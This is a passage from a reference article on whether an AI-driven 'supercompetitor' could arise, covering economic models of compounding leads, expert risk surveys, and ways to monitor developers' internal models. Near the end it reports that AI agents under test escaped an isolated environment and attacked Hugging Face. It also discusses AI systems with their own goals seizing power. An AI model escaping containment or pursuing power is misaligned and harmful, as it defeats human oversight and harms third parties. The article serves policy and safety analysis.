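# Whether the rise of a supercompetitor can be prevented, and how societies might prepare for it

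## What a supercompetitor would be

A supercompetitor is an actor whose lead in AI-supplied cognitive work lets it out-compete all others in most fields at once and stay ahead. The actor could be a company, a state or an AI system. Cognitive work is whatever people now do mainly by thinking, such as research, engineering, planning, trading, persuasion and military staff work. An actor has a cognitive advantage when it can do more of this work than its rivals, or do it better or faster. Nobody is close to being a supercompetitor today. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (80,000 Hours, 2025) notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world output and no company earns as much as 1%. The worry is that AI could change this, and that rivals would then no longer catch up as they usually do.

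### The word and its history

In biology, *Cell competition from development to neurodegeneration* (Costa-Rodrigues, Couceiro and Moreno, 2021) defines a supercompetitor as a mutated cell that outcompetes the normal cells around it. In fruit flies, overproducing a single protein called Myc is enough to turn a cell into a supercompetitor. It can then take over a tissue by killing its neighbours, even if they are healthy, because they are less fit than it is.

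In business strategy, the word has a milder meaning. *The New Supercompetitors* (Thomas Hubbard, Paul Leinwand and Cesare Mainardi, *strategy+business*, 2014) applies it to a company that changes the dynamics of its business environment by competing on its distinctive capabilities, the few things it can do consistently well. Amazon and IKEA are among its examples. An industry may have several supercompetitors at a time, each with its own way of competing, and a rival finds it nearly impossible to beat one of them by competing the same way.

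Two limits stop these companies from expanding into every business. Distinctive capabilities are expensive, so most winning companies can support only three to six and stay out of businesses that need others. Many capabilities also do not scale. Gerald Stevens, a company that bought up local American florists in the late 1990s, lost more than $170 million after finding that nobody could manage weddings, funerals and fresh stock from a national head office.

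If the word also covers a lead in AI across most fields, neither limit applies. That wider sense is not standard, and writers on AI discuss much the same prospect under other names. The closest is Hadshar's "overwhelming cognitive advantage", in which an actor has so much more skilled AI labour than anyone else that it can directly overpower a country, or even the rest of the world. Others write of "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over their work, and perhaps no human is left in charge. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's "intelligence curse" describes governments that no longer depend on their citizens' labour and so lose a reason to serve them.

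### Neighbouring ideas

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied two of the older terms, one of which is "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The definition is deliberately broad enough to include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a self-enforcing moral code that everyone had adopted. A singleton could arise without a lead in AI or any competition, since states could agree to form one. Unlike a singleton, a supercompetitor could exist alongside independent powers. For example, a company could beat everyone at nearly everything while still paying taxes to a government.

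Bostrom also describes how an agency with a decisive technological lead could become a singleton, by using that lead to stop others from catching up, above all in the technologies that matter for its own security. He does not treat a singleton as bad in itself, because it could end arms races and solve other coordination problems that independent states cannot. His main reservation is that a bad singleton would have no neighbours that could overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or shame it by their example, as badly run states do today.

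His later term, decisive strategic advantage, means a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. An actor might hold such an advantage for years without using it to found a singleton. It also requires more than supercompetition does, because out-trading and out-inventing every other country does not by itself disarm one that has nuclear missiles. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, use the term in this military sense, for an advantage sufficient to neutralise adversaries' deterrence and defence.

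Ordinary monopoly is at the other end. It requires market power, the ability to set prices or terms without losing customers to rivals, in only one market. Most economic writing on AI concerns this kind of monopoly. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* examines whether the market for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, will end as "winner-take-all". Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, wants American policymakers to keep the market for commercial AI systems diversified and open to challenge, partly because competition drives innovation. Both papers are about who sells AI, but a supercompetitor might sell none. It could keep its best models to itself and use them to enter other firms' markets, while having no recorded share of the AI market.

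The most closely related concept is extreme power concentration, which Stead and Hobbs define in three parts: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, the actor uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The definition of a supercompetitor requires only the first. A supercompetitor might make most people richer and leave their votes intact. Conversely, a general who seized a country with AI-controlled weapons bought abroad could satisfy all three parts without leading anyone in AI, if his hold lasted and reached far enough.

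### Why AI-supplied thinking differs from earlier advantages

A model is software whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its parameters or weights. Training is the computation that sets those numbers, and running the model means using them to answer a question or carry out a task. Both use compute, the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. Training is a large up-front cost for the developer (80,000 Hours cites an estimate of $480 million for xAI's Grok 4), whereas the cost of running a model grows with the number of copies in use. A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Many frontier developers keep their weights private and sell access to their models. An open-weight model is one whose weights have been published, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

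A lead can therefore come from a better model or from more compute to run an equally good one, and compute is concentrated in a few companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute, according to Stead and Hobbs, and Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026.

The compute buys a workforce unlike any earlier one. An employer with one brilliant AI chemist can have ten thousand for the price of running them, and they may work many times faster than a person. A human chemist can't be copied, and can ask for more money or leave. With AI, the employer can turn money into skilled labour without recruiting or persuading anyone. 80,000 Hours points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million, all of whom must be convinced that the work is at least acceptable.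 AI could also automate many kinds of labour at once, whereas the mill and the printing press each replaced one.

Large organisations have always had a brake, though, and it is worth asking whether AI releases it. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, build an economic model of the question. In their worked example a firm of $m$ workers, human or AI, produces per worker

$$\frac{F}{m} = L \cdot e^{1.75\,m/(1+m)} \cdot (1+m)^{c-1}$$

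Here $L$ is the competence of the team and $c$ measures how well its members coordinate. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which comes quickly and then levels off. The last term is the drag of meetings, lost information and diverging interests, which gets worse with size as long as $c$ is below 1. Output per worker peaks at

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-c} - 1$$

Ordinary human workers in the example have $c = 0.75$, so the best firm size is six workers. At $c = 0.99$ it would be 174. Once $c$ passes 1 there is no best size, because a larger firm always produces more per worker.

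The second formula does not include competence. More capable AI raises output without favouring giant firms, and in the fuller model it can even shrink firms, because a manager with good AI agents needs fewer colleagues. Giant firms emerge when coordination improves. Imas and colleagues give three reasons why it might: copies of one model share the same weights, can hand over their entire working state without summarising it, and can pursue a common objective. But present systems fall well short of this. In one study they cite, teams of AI agents failed on 41–87% of tasks across benchmark workflows. In another, adding agents cut performance on sequential planning by 39–70%. Both results date from 2025, which is old in this field. More recently, though, OpenAI researchers who run thousands of agents in parallel on open mathematical problems have reported that agents trained together can still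 drift into working separately.

The three economists and computer scientists work at Google DeepMind, itself a frontier developer, and they stress that these are scenarios that follow from assumptions, not forecasts. Their example assumes that any firm can run copies of the same AI at the same price. In equilibrium, firms only break even. The giant firm is therefore not a supercompetitor, despite its size, because a newcomer could immediately run an identical workforce. Size becomes a lasting lead only if other firms cannot get equally good AI or enough compute to run it.

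### Who might hold the lead

A company is the obvious candidate for a supercompetitor, because companies now have the most advanced AI. A state could also take over its companies' projects or build its own. In that case, it matters whether the state's institutions or a single ruler holds the lead. Heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them. Stead and Hobbs observe that loyal AI systems could replace these people and carry out the leader's will directly. They say the same of chief executives and their boards.

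The remaining candidate is an AI system that pursues goals of its own. Whether a single such system would win is disputed. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) grants that the parts of an AI system, unlike the members of a human organisation, can share one set of goals. But it argues that moving information around still gets harder as an AI system grows, and that a system with several objectives would have to balance varied needs and would not necessarily seek power over the world. These arguments give reason to doubt that one system must win, but they do not show that several would stay evenly matched.

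It matters who might hold this power, because a measure that stops one holder may strengthen another. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for a company to seize power but, as 80,000 Hours concedes, may make it easier for officials to do so. Merging rival projects into one would lower the chance that an AI system escapes control, by removing the competitive pressure to skimp on safety. It would also leave whoever runs the merged project without a comparable rival.

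The different kinds of holder can also overlap. Hadshar illustrates this with an invented scenario in which the American government pulls all AI development into a secret council to keep ahead of China. The leading company takes three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. A few years later, the state is still formally in control, but the company's executives are steering the council through the advice the company's AI systems give.

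### How experts rank the risk

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent attempt to compare AI risks, ranks concentrated power near the top. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts in 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each of the 24 risks that fell within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic meant, for instance, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy.

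If governments and companies carry on as they are, "power centralization" ranks fourth by average severity, at 3.47 out of 5. The three risks above it all scored 3.49, so the exact rank means little. The experts gave it an 18% chance of catastrophic harm (95% confidence interval: 12.1% to 24.8%). When all participants chose their three greatest worries from the full list, 23.5% included it, behind only weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

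In a second scenario, governments and companies make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts against AI risks. The panel's estimated chance of catastrophe from power centralization then falls to 11%. Its estimate for competitive dynamics, the risk that racing developers release unsafe systems, falls from about 17% to 7%. The estimate for power centralization started higher and fell less, which suggests that the panel expected ordinary measures to reduce that risk less. However, different experts rated different risks, and each had to imagine what the pragmatic efforts would be.

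There are good reasons to treat the absolute figures with caution. Saeri and colleagues point out that their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The category is also much broader than a supercompetitor, since it includes any AI-driven concentration of power and resources that leads to unfair shares and greater inequality. Someone worried about a few very rich technology companies would have rated the same category as someone worried about world domination.

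### Where policy can act

A lead in AI has to pass through several stages before it does lasting damage, and policy can intervene at each. First, the lead has to grow large, which depends on who gets chips, talent and data, how fast the leader's methods spread to others, and how strongly AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Second, the leader has to turn its lead into power. Even a company with far better AI than anyone else needs customers, permits, land and electricity, and it commands no army unless someone connects its systems to one. Laws, contracts and the design of the AI systems can all limit how much control the company gains. Finally, the damage depends on how well everyone else withstands a leader that emerges anyway, for example whether a government can still check the leader's claims, and run its own hospitals and power grid, without the leader's AI.

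None of these stages can replace the others. Limiting the size of a lead works best before the lead exists, when its danger is hardest to prove. Resilience helps against any of the three kinds of holder, but it takes years to build. A large enough lead could also overwhelm the other defences. 80,000 Hours accepts that if only one developer had vastly superior AI, what happened next would arguably be up to that developer.

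## How a lead in AI grows or closes

A lead in AI grows when the leader improves faster than its rivals can copy it, and shrinks when copying is faster. Training costs, economies of scale, reinvested revenue and AI-assisted research all help the leader. Diffusion, the spread of the leader's capability through imitation, publication, hiring, purchase or theft, helps its rivals. Several economists have modeled these forces, with results ranging from a market where the lead closes on its own to one bloc becoming a hundred times richer than the other. Much of the difference comes from the models' assumptions about how much AI speeds up AI research.

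### What widens a lead

Korinek and Vipra (2024) argue in *Concentrating Intelligence* that a developer pays to train a model only once, so the developer with the most customers can spread that cost most widely. The same model can also check computer code, plan a holiday or give health advice, so its owner can enter a new industry without paying for most of the training again. This second saving matters more for a supercompetitor, which has to win in most fields at once.

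Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fourfold a year over fifteen years, and that spending on it has grown about threefold a year, after allowing for cheaper chips. At that rate, staying at the frontier costs more than nine times as much after two years. If the market stayed the same size, it could support fewer and fewer frontier developers, and eventually only one, which economists call a natural monopoly. But the market for AI is also growing, and Korinek and Vipra leave open whether training costs or expected profits will rise faster.

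Compute also attracts engineers, who like to work where there are enough chips to build the best models and who gain from working beside one another. New specialists need years of training, so a newcomer often has to hire from the leaders and pay a premium. Data also helps large incumbents. Google can train on YouTube and Meta on Facebook and Instagram, while more and more of the web is closed to outsiders. In one count, 79% of American news sites had blocked OpenAI's data-collecting programs.

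User data gives AI developers a weaker advantage than it gives search engines or social networks. ChatGPT doesn't work better for one person when a friend joins, and conversations with users are not the main source of better models. Korinek and Vipra also cite a result by the economist Joshua Gans that if the benefit of each extra batch of data falls steeply enough, the firm with less data can gain more from the next batch than the leader does.

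They still worry that the market could "tip". Many online platforms went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses before one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Investors may be accepting losses in AI because each hopes to own such a survivor.

All of these advantages existed in earlier industries in some form, but the research feedback loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, is much less familiar. A developer with better internal models can finish the next model sooner, use that one to finish the following one sooner still, and so widen its lead. It can do this without customers, using models it has never released. According to Korinek and Vipra, the loop widens the lead only if further progress does not become harder too quickly.

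AI developers first used AI in their own work for writing code. Google said in 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code. But the share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of the pace of research. If a team spends most of its time waiting for chips to run experiments, writing the code in half the time shortens the project only slightly. Running more copies of a model may also speed up research less than using a better model. Imas and colleagues report a September 2026 estimate by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown that coordination among many agents accounts for less than 10% of recent frontier breakthroughs. He credits the rest to single agents that can work on a problem for longer. If he is right, a rival with fewer chips but an equally good model would trail by less in research than in chips.

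### What closes it

The early history of chatbots shows how quickly a lead can disappear. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, sixteen developers had passed the original GPT-4 on a public leaderboard where users choose the better of two models' answers. Anthropic had briefly taken first place in March 2024, and Google DeepMind took it in August before OpenAI won it back with an update. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had a model in the top three within seventeen months.

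By then the leading models were hard to tell apart. Users could expect OpenAI's best model to beat the runner-up in about 55% of comparisons, the fourth-placed model in about 58%, and the original GPT-4 in about 71%. The sixteen had reached the level of the original GPT-4, where the leader stood twenty months earlier, but the leader had since improved. Such a leaderboard measures whether people like the answers to their own requests. Two models could score about the same on it but differ greatly in abilities closer to what a supercompetitor would need, such as designing chips.

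AI methods have spread between developers in several ways. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk had helped to found OpenAI before he started xAI. Until late 2022 most developers also published their model designs fairly freely, but competition has since ended this. Hiring can also help the leader. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, in a deal that included a $650 million licence.

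Secrecy does not stop imitation, because rivals can learn a good deal about how a product was made from the product itself. Tom Davidson gives examples in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph of how performance rose with the compute spent on answering. The graph alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. The Chinese developer DeepSeek copied and improved on American training techniques to build its R1 model. Rivals can also buy access to a model and train their own on its outputs, or buy a chip or a robot and take it apart.

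Open-weight models spread capability further, and companies that are behind often have the best reason to publish them. Meta came late to large language models, and its first Llama model, released in February 2023, was clearly below the frontier. Korinek and Vipra argue that giving it away was the only way for Meta to matter in the market. It also cost Meta little, since Meta earns its money from advertising. Other firms could then build on Llama without paying to train their own model.

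Prices also fell. OpenAI cut the price of generating a given amount of text with its GPT-4 models by 92% in under twenty months, and many observers thought that the leading developers were barely covering the cost of running their models. Low prices help followers because they can buy the leader's capability for their own work, and because the leader earns less money to reinvest in compute.

### A simple model of the balance

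The two sides can be put into a small model, which is an illustration made for this reference and not a forecast. Let $L$ be the leader's capability and $F$ the follower's. The leader's own research raises its level at a rate $g$ a year, and the follower copies, closing the gap at a rate $d$ a year:

$$\dot L = gL, \qquad \dot F = d\,(L - F)$$

The dots mean change per year. When the follower is far behind, it has plenty to copy and grows faster than the leader. As it gets closer there is less to copy, and it slows down. It settles where the two grow equally fast, which happens when

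$$\frac{F}{L} = \frac{d}{d+g}$$

With $d = 2$, the gap would halve about every four months if the leader stood still. With the same $d$ and $g = 0.5$, the leader improves by about 65% a year, and the follower settles at 80% of the leader's level. With $g = 10$, the leader improves tenfold in under three months, and the follower settles at 17%. If the follower also does its own research, $g$ is the difference between the two research rates, and the formula is the same.

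Only the ratio of $g$ to $d$ matters here. A leader that cuts $d$ from 2 to 0.5 by keeping its methods secret lowers the follower from 80% to 50% without speeding up.

So far, every lead has a limit. That can change if $g$ rises with the lead, as it would with a strong research feedback loop. Suppose that $g$ starts at $g_0$ and rises by $k$ for each multiple of the follower's capability by which the leader is ahead:

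$$g = g_0 + k\left(\frac{L}{F} - 1\right)$$

The follower's growth from copying rises with the lead in the same way, at the rate $d$, because a larger gap leaves more to copy. If $k$ is smaller than $d$, copying eventually wins and the ratio settles at

$$\frac{L}{F} = 1 + \frac{g_0}{d-k}$$

With $d = 2$, $g_0 = 0.5$ and $k = 1$, the follower still holds 67% of the leader's level. At $k = 1.9$ it holds 17%. At $k = 2$ or above, the gap has no stable level and grows for as long as the loop continues. A modest change in the strength of the loop can therefore turn a manageable gap into one that grows without limit, and measurements taken while the gap is still small might not show whether $k$ has reached 2.

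The model leaves out a lot. It treats capability as a single number, and the follower copies at a constant rate even if it lacks the chips to run what it has copied.

### Simulations of compounding advantage

Sytsma (2026) builds a fuller model of two competing blocs in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead that prevents the follower from restoring the balance within any useful time. He distinguishes this from Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

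His model tracks the gap in the quality of the two blocs' AI, $x$, and the gap in how widely they use it, $z$. Both are logarithms of ratios, so zero means equality. Once any initial head start has faded, and while hardware is plentiful, the gaps change each year by

$$\dot x = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \dot z = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

The term $\lambda_x$ is the effect of the quality gap on itself. When it is negative, imitation shrinks the gap. At −0.14, for instance, the gap halves in about five years. The gap grows when $\lambda_x$ is positive, because the leader can use its better AI to improve its AI further. The term $\lambda_z$ is the effect of the gap in use on itself, and it is always negative in the simulations because markets fill up and followers adopt AI. The other two terms link the gaps. A bloc that uses AI more widely learns from doing so ($\beta$), and better AI encourages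 wider use ($\rho$).

The lead then grows without limit if either of two conditions holds:

$$\lambda_x + \lambda_z > 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \beta\rho > \lambda_x\lambda_z$$

The first condition holds when research builds on itself faster than the leader's advantage in use fades. The second can hold even when each gap would shrink without the other's effect on it. In one of Sytsma's worked cases, $\lambda_x$ and $\lambda_z$ are both −0.2 and $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.9, so $\beta\rho$ is 0.81, which exceeds $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ at 0.04. The lead grows because use improves the AI and better AI widens its use, faster than imitation closes the gaps.

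A shortage of hardware can also help the leader stay ahead. The richer bloc can build more data centres, use more AI in them, learn more from that use and become richer still. The shortage slows the leader, but if the leader reinvests enough of its income, the shortage also prevents the follower from catching up.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, simulating twenty years in each run and drawing most parameters evenly from wide ranges because nobody knows their true values. The leader began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly. In each of the eight combinations, between 20% and 24% of runs headed back towards equality. Between 39% and 62% ended with the leader at least a hundred times richer, and longer head starts made this more common. In the remaining runs the gap was growing slowly, and after twenty years the leader was on average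 only about 30% richer.

These shares depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He let $\lambda_x$ vary from −0.30 to 0.50, which means about five-eighths of the runs assumed self-reinforcing research from the start. Those runs made up 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a hundredfold gap. By a rough calculation from the even sampling, about 78% of the runs with self-reinforcing research reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the runs without it.

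The upper limit of 0.50 is a guess based on several other guesses. Sytsma starts from an estimate that automated research would make AI software improve three to six times as fast, and takes four as a middle value. He then assumes that half of this progress matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up remains despite imitation. The calculation gives an extra speed for the leader, like $g$ in the simple model above. But he multiplies the gap by this number, so the leader's extra speed keeps growing as it pulls ahead. This is a much stronger assumption than a constant extra speed, and the estimate alone does not support it.

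He also tested whether a follower could still recover after the leader had become five times richer. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's advanced chips, supply chains and data centres, which slows the leader's research and expansion. In "ecosystem containment", the follower and its allies use procurement rules and technical standards to keep the leader's AI out of other markets. The table gives the percentage of hundredfold gaps that each policy prevented by year 20.

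| Policy and cause of the lead | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, with self-reinforcing research | 3.0 | 6.2 | 11.5 |
| Containment, with self-reinforcing research | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Denial, without it | 30.1 | 67.5 | 92.8 |
| Containment, without it | 9.6 | 14.5 | 19.3 |

Even strong denial delayed the hundredfold gap by only about a year on average when the lead came from self-reinforcing research. Denial worked better when it began earlier, but even then it prevented the gap in only about a quarter of these cases. The follower has much more time if the lead comes from use and investment, because those leads took longer to become extreme and late action still worked well against them.

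The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and works reliably. It leaves out alliances and most of the ways governments would respond to a rival's rise. Sytsma also notes that if followers caught up faster as the gap widened, a runaway lead would settle at a very large but finite size. The simple model includes this faster catch-up, so its leads stay limited until the feedback is strong enough to overcome it.

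### One country against the rest

Sytsma's blocs diverge because their AI differs in quality or use. Forethought's essay asks whether size alone could be enough. Economies have grown roughly exponentially in recent history. If two countries grow at the same exponential rate, the larger one stays the same number of times larger. Davidson argues that AI able to do both mental and physical work could change this, because a country could then turn its output directly into more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. Growth would get faster as the economy got bigger. He illustrates this with

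$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's starting output and $k$ is a constant. Suppose that one country starts at 2 and another at 1. When $kt$ reaches 0.25, their outputs are 4 and 1.33, so the first is three times as large. At 0.4 they are 10 and 1.67, and it is six times as large. Nothing distinguishes the two except that one began bigger. Most economists, as Davidson acknowledges, do not expect AI to accelerate growth very much.

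Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as a single economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world would be the larger bloc if it traded together, and it would pull ahead. To pull ahead itself, a country therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Davidson thinks an American lead in AI could raise the country's own share to about 70%, by analogy with Britain's rise in the industrial revolution.

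But no country makes everything it needs. The United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about chip-making machines before it could make advanced chips alone. Davidson replies that the setback might be brief. If a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still do so, and at very high growth rates it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to bargain for terms that kept it ahead.

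He finds diffusion the hardest objection to answer. Even if America had all the best AI, most of the world's workers, factories and raw materials would be elsewhere. American companies would compete to sell their AI's advice to manufacturers in, say, Germany, who would use it to build better robots there. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made Americans richer and restrict trade with friendly democracies.

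Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. Davidson thinks this is most likely if America and its allies extend their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power might also attempt it. He leaves out military intervention, although a country facing permanent economic irrelevance would have strong reasons to consider it.

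A country could make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country far ahead when it becomes possible to collect the rest could claim most of it, and would still hold it after others caught up technologically. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of these resources.

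### Models in which concentration is not the default

AI could also make markets less concentrated. *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (Firooz, Leduc and Liu, 2026) studies firms that use AI and finds that large firms gain first and smaller ones later. Adopting AI has a fixed cost in the model, so at first only large firms find it worthwhile. As AI gets cheaper, these firms use more of it and take customers from everyone else. Smaller firms also start to adopt AI as its price falls, and once enough of them have, they win back market share.

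In the three economists' calibrated model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. A Census Bureau survey put American adoption at about 18% around the start of 2026, so the economists conclude that further adoption should reduce concentration. But the margin is thin, and when they fit the model to today's economy, it yields an adoption rate of 15.2%, almost exactly at the peak.

They also compared changes in AI hiring with changes in concentration across nearly ninety American industries. Between 2010 and 2018, the largest firm gained a greater share of sales in industries that hired more AI workers. Between 2019 and 2025, that link almost vanished. But markups of price over cost rose with AI hiring in both periods, so firms that use AI may be gaining market power even where they are not gaining market share. The paper is an incomplete draft, and they caution that these are correlations.

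Firooz and colleagues also assume that new AI producers can enter the market freely until none earns more than the cost of entry. This assumption is reasonable for studying how AI affects shops and manufacturers, but it rules out a supercompetitor. Their result would not apply if a single developer held the best AI and refused to sell it.

Imas and colleagues also let any firm run the same AI, but their model can still produce one giant firm. Firm size depends on how well the AI copies coordinate, not on how skilled they are. In their worked example, the best firm size is about seven copies both for AI that matches the average human and for AI that beats every human at each task but coordinates no better.

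Once coordination is good enough to remove the limit on a firm's size, a single AI firm takes over any market that can absorb unlimited output. Small markets can still support human and mixed firms, since demand is too low to reward unlimited size. If AI improves further, even the dominant AI firm shrinks, because it needs fewer copies to supply everything its customers want.

The example also shows how weaker competitors can keep up by combining different strengths. A coder who writes badly and a writer who codes badly each have a competence of 1.8 alone, but a balanced team of them has a competence of 5. Copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so they cannot help one another in this way. Followers with varied staff and varied models might therefore beat a leader whose single model is better on average, at least until that model is good at everything.

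### The case that no supercompetitor will arise

Some people doubt that AI will matter enough for a lead in it to be dangerous. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that generative AI would add only 0.07% a year to growth over a decade. If that were right, a monopoly on AI would be an ordinary problem for competition authorities.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI may transform the economy, but they expect this to take decades. Factories took that long to reorganise around electricity, and firms, hospitals and governments must likewise learn what AI is good for, change how they work and satisfy their regulators. On this view, a leader in AI would not quickly gain power from better models, because it would have to wait for its customers to adapt, and its rivals would use that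 time to catch up.

Evidence from 2023 and 2024 fits this account well, since rivals nearly caught up with OpenAI despite its early lead. But people still did most of the research then. A developer that uses AI to improve its own AI needs only its own staff and data centres to adapt, so slow adoption elsewhere would not hold back this feedback loop. Slow adoption would matter later, when the developer tried to turn better AI into income or political influence.

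A lead of a few months could also give a much larger advantage if progress became faster. In the simple model, a follower that only copies is about five months behind when $g = 0.5$, and the leader is 1.25 times as capable. When $g = 10$, the follower is only about two months behind, but the leader is six times as capable, so measuring the lead only in months would miss the growth in the capability gap.

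Forethought's essay makes a similar calculation for a company. Suppose one company has the best AI to itself for a while and acquires $1 trillion of factories, robots and other physical capital, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion after nine more months of monopoly. If it doubled once a year, which was Davidson's estimate for the period just after human-level AI, it would reach about $1.7 trillion in the same time. Davidson called the company's success plausible but unlikely. He later added that he had been thinking about too early a stage, and that AI that had already been through a burst of self-improvement might make capital double fast enough. The company would also have to keep its monopoly throughout, while governments watched it build an industrial base that it could use to make weapons.

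## Monitoring: how a dangerous lead might be noticed

A dangerous lead would probably show first in a developer's own records, because the developer knows how good its best model is before anyone else does. An observer would want to compare that model with the closest rival's best model and see whether the gap is growing. Public leaderboards and sales figures are poor evidence for this, since a developer can leave its best model out of both. Most of the useful evidence has to come from inside the company, through disclosure laws, outside evaluators or employees who speak up.

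### Signs of a lead

Compute is the easiest sign to observe. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city and is visible in satellite photographs. Chip makers know who buys their chips, cloud companies know who rents them, and listed companies report what they spend on buildings and equipment. But the same chips can be used to serve customers one week and to run thousands of automated AI researchers the next, with little change in electricity use. Only the developer knows how it divides its compute between customers and research, so a regulator would have to demand that figure. Even then, one developer may be far ahead of another with the same compute if it has found a much more efficient way to train its models.

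The research feedback loop is harder to see. Staff estimates of the time AI saves them are hardly better measures of the pace of research than the share of code AI writes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a more direct approach. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, interviewed Anthropic's staff and analysed internal data that the company supplied over about eleven weeks. It first estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving, and then how much of any change was due to AI.

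METR concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that help from AI explained most of the difference. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the speed-up may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, not to messier work. They add that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the speed-up look larger than it was.

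An observer would need to measure every frontier developer on the same tests and in the same months to establish that one company has a lead. A reliable estimate for that company alone is not enough, because its rivals may have sped up just as much.

Monitoring only a developer's released models can miss a speed-up, because those models may be months behind its internal ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging only by Anthropic's public models, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. That argument fails when the unreleased models are included. Adding the latest of them raised one estimate of the speed-up from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

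A model's name is not enough to compare internal and public use, however. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that a company may configure a model differently for its own use, give it privileged access to company systems and set it to higher-stakes work. It may also let each internal copy run for much longer than any customer could afford. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues therefore want developers to report how they use and manage their internal models, what the models can do, and what safeguards are in place.

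A wide gap can also have an innocent cause. A developer may hold back a model because it failed a safety test or costs too much to run. If regulators treated every wide gap as a sign of hoarding, developers could narrow it by releasing models too early.

The last kind of evidence is success that is hard to explain. Exchanges and financial regulators can see who trades unusually well, and intelligence agencies, security firms and victims can see who gets into protected computers. Its trading or its break-ins might reveal a supercompetitor even if it refused all inspection. But of ten thousand equally skilled trading firms, about ten would beat the market ten years in a row by luck alone. A careful leader could also hide its success by spreading its trades across many subsidiaries.

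A cyberattack is harder to overlook, but the victim may not know whose AI carried it out. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack several days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. One of the models was unreleased, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, so outsiders could not have identified it from anything on sale.

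### Why a fixed compute threshold loses its meaning

Lawmakers have mostly used training compute to decide which developers must report. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and it is harder to dispute than a judgement about capability. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than $10^{26}$.

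Better training methods make such numbers go out of date. If efficiency improves by a factor of $r$ each year, a model that needs $C_0$ operations today will need

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{r^t}$$

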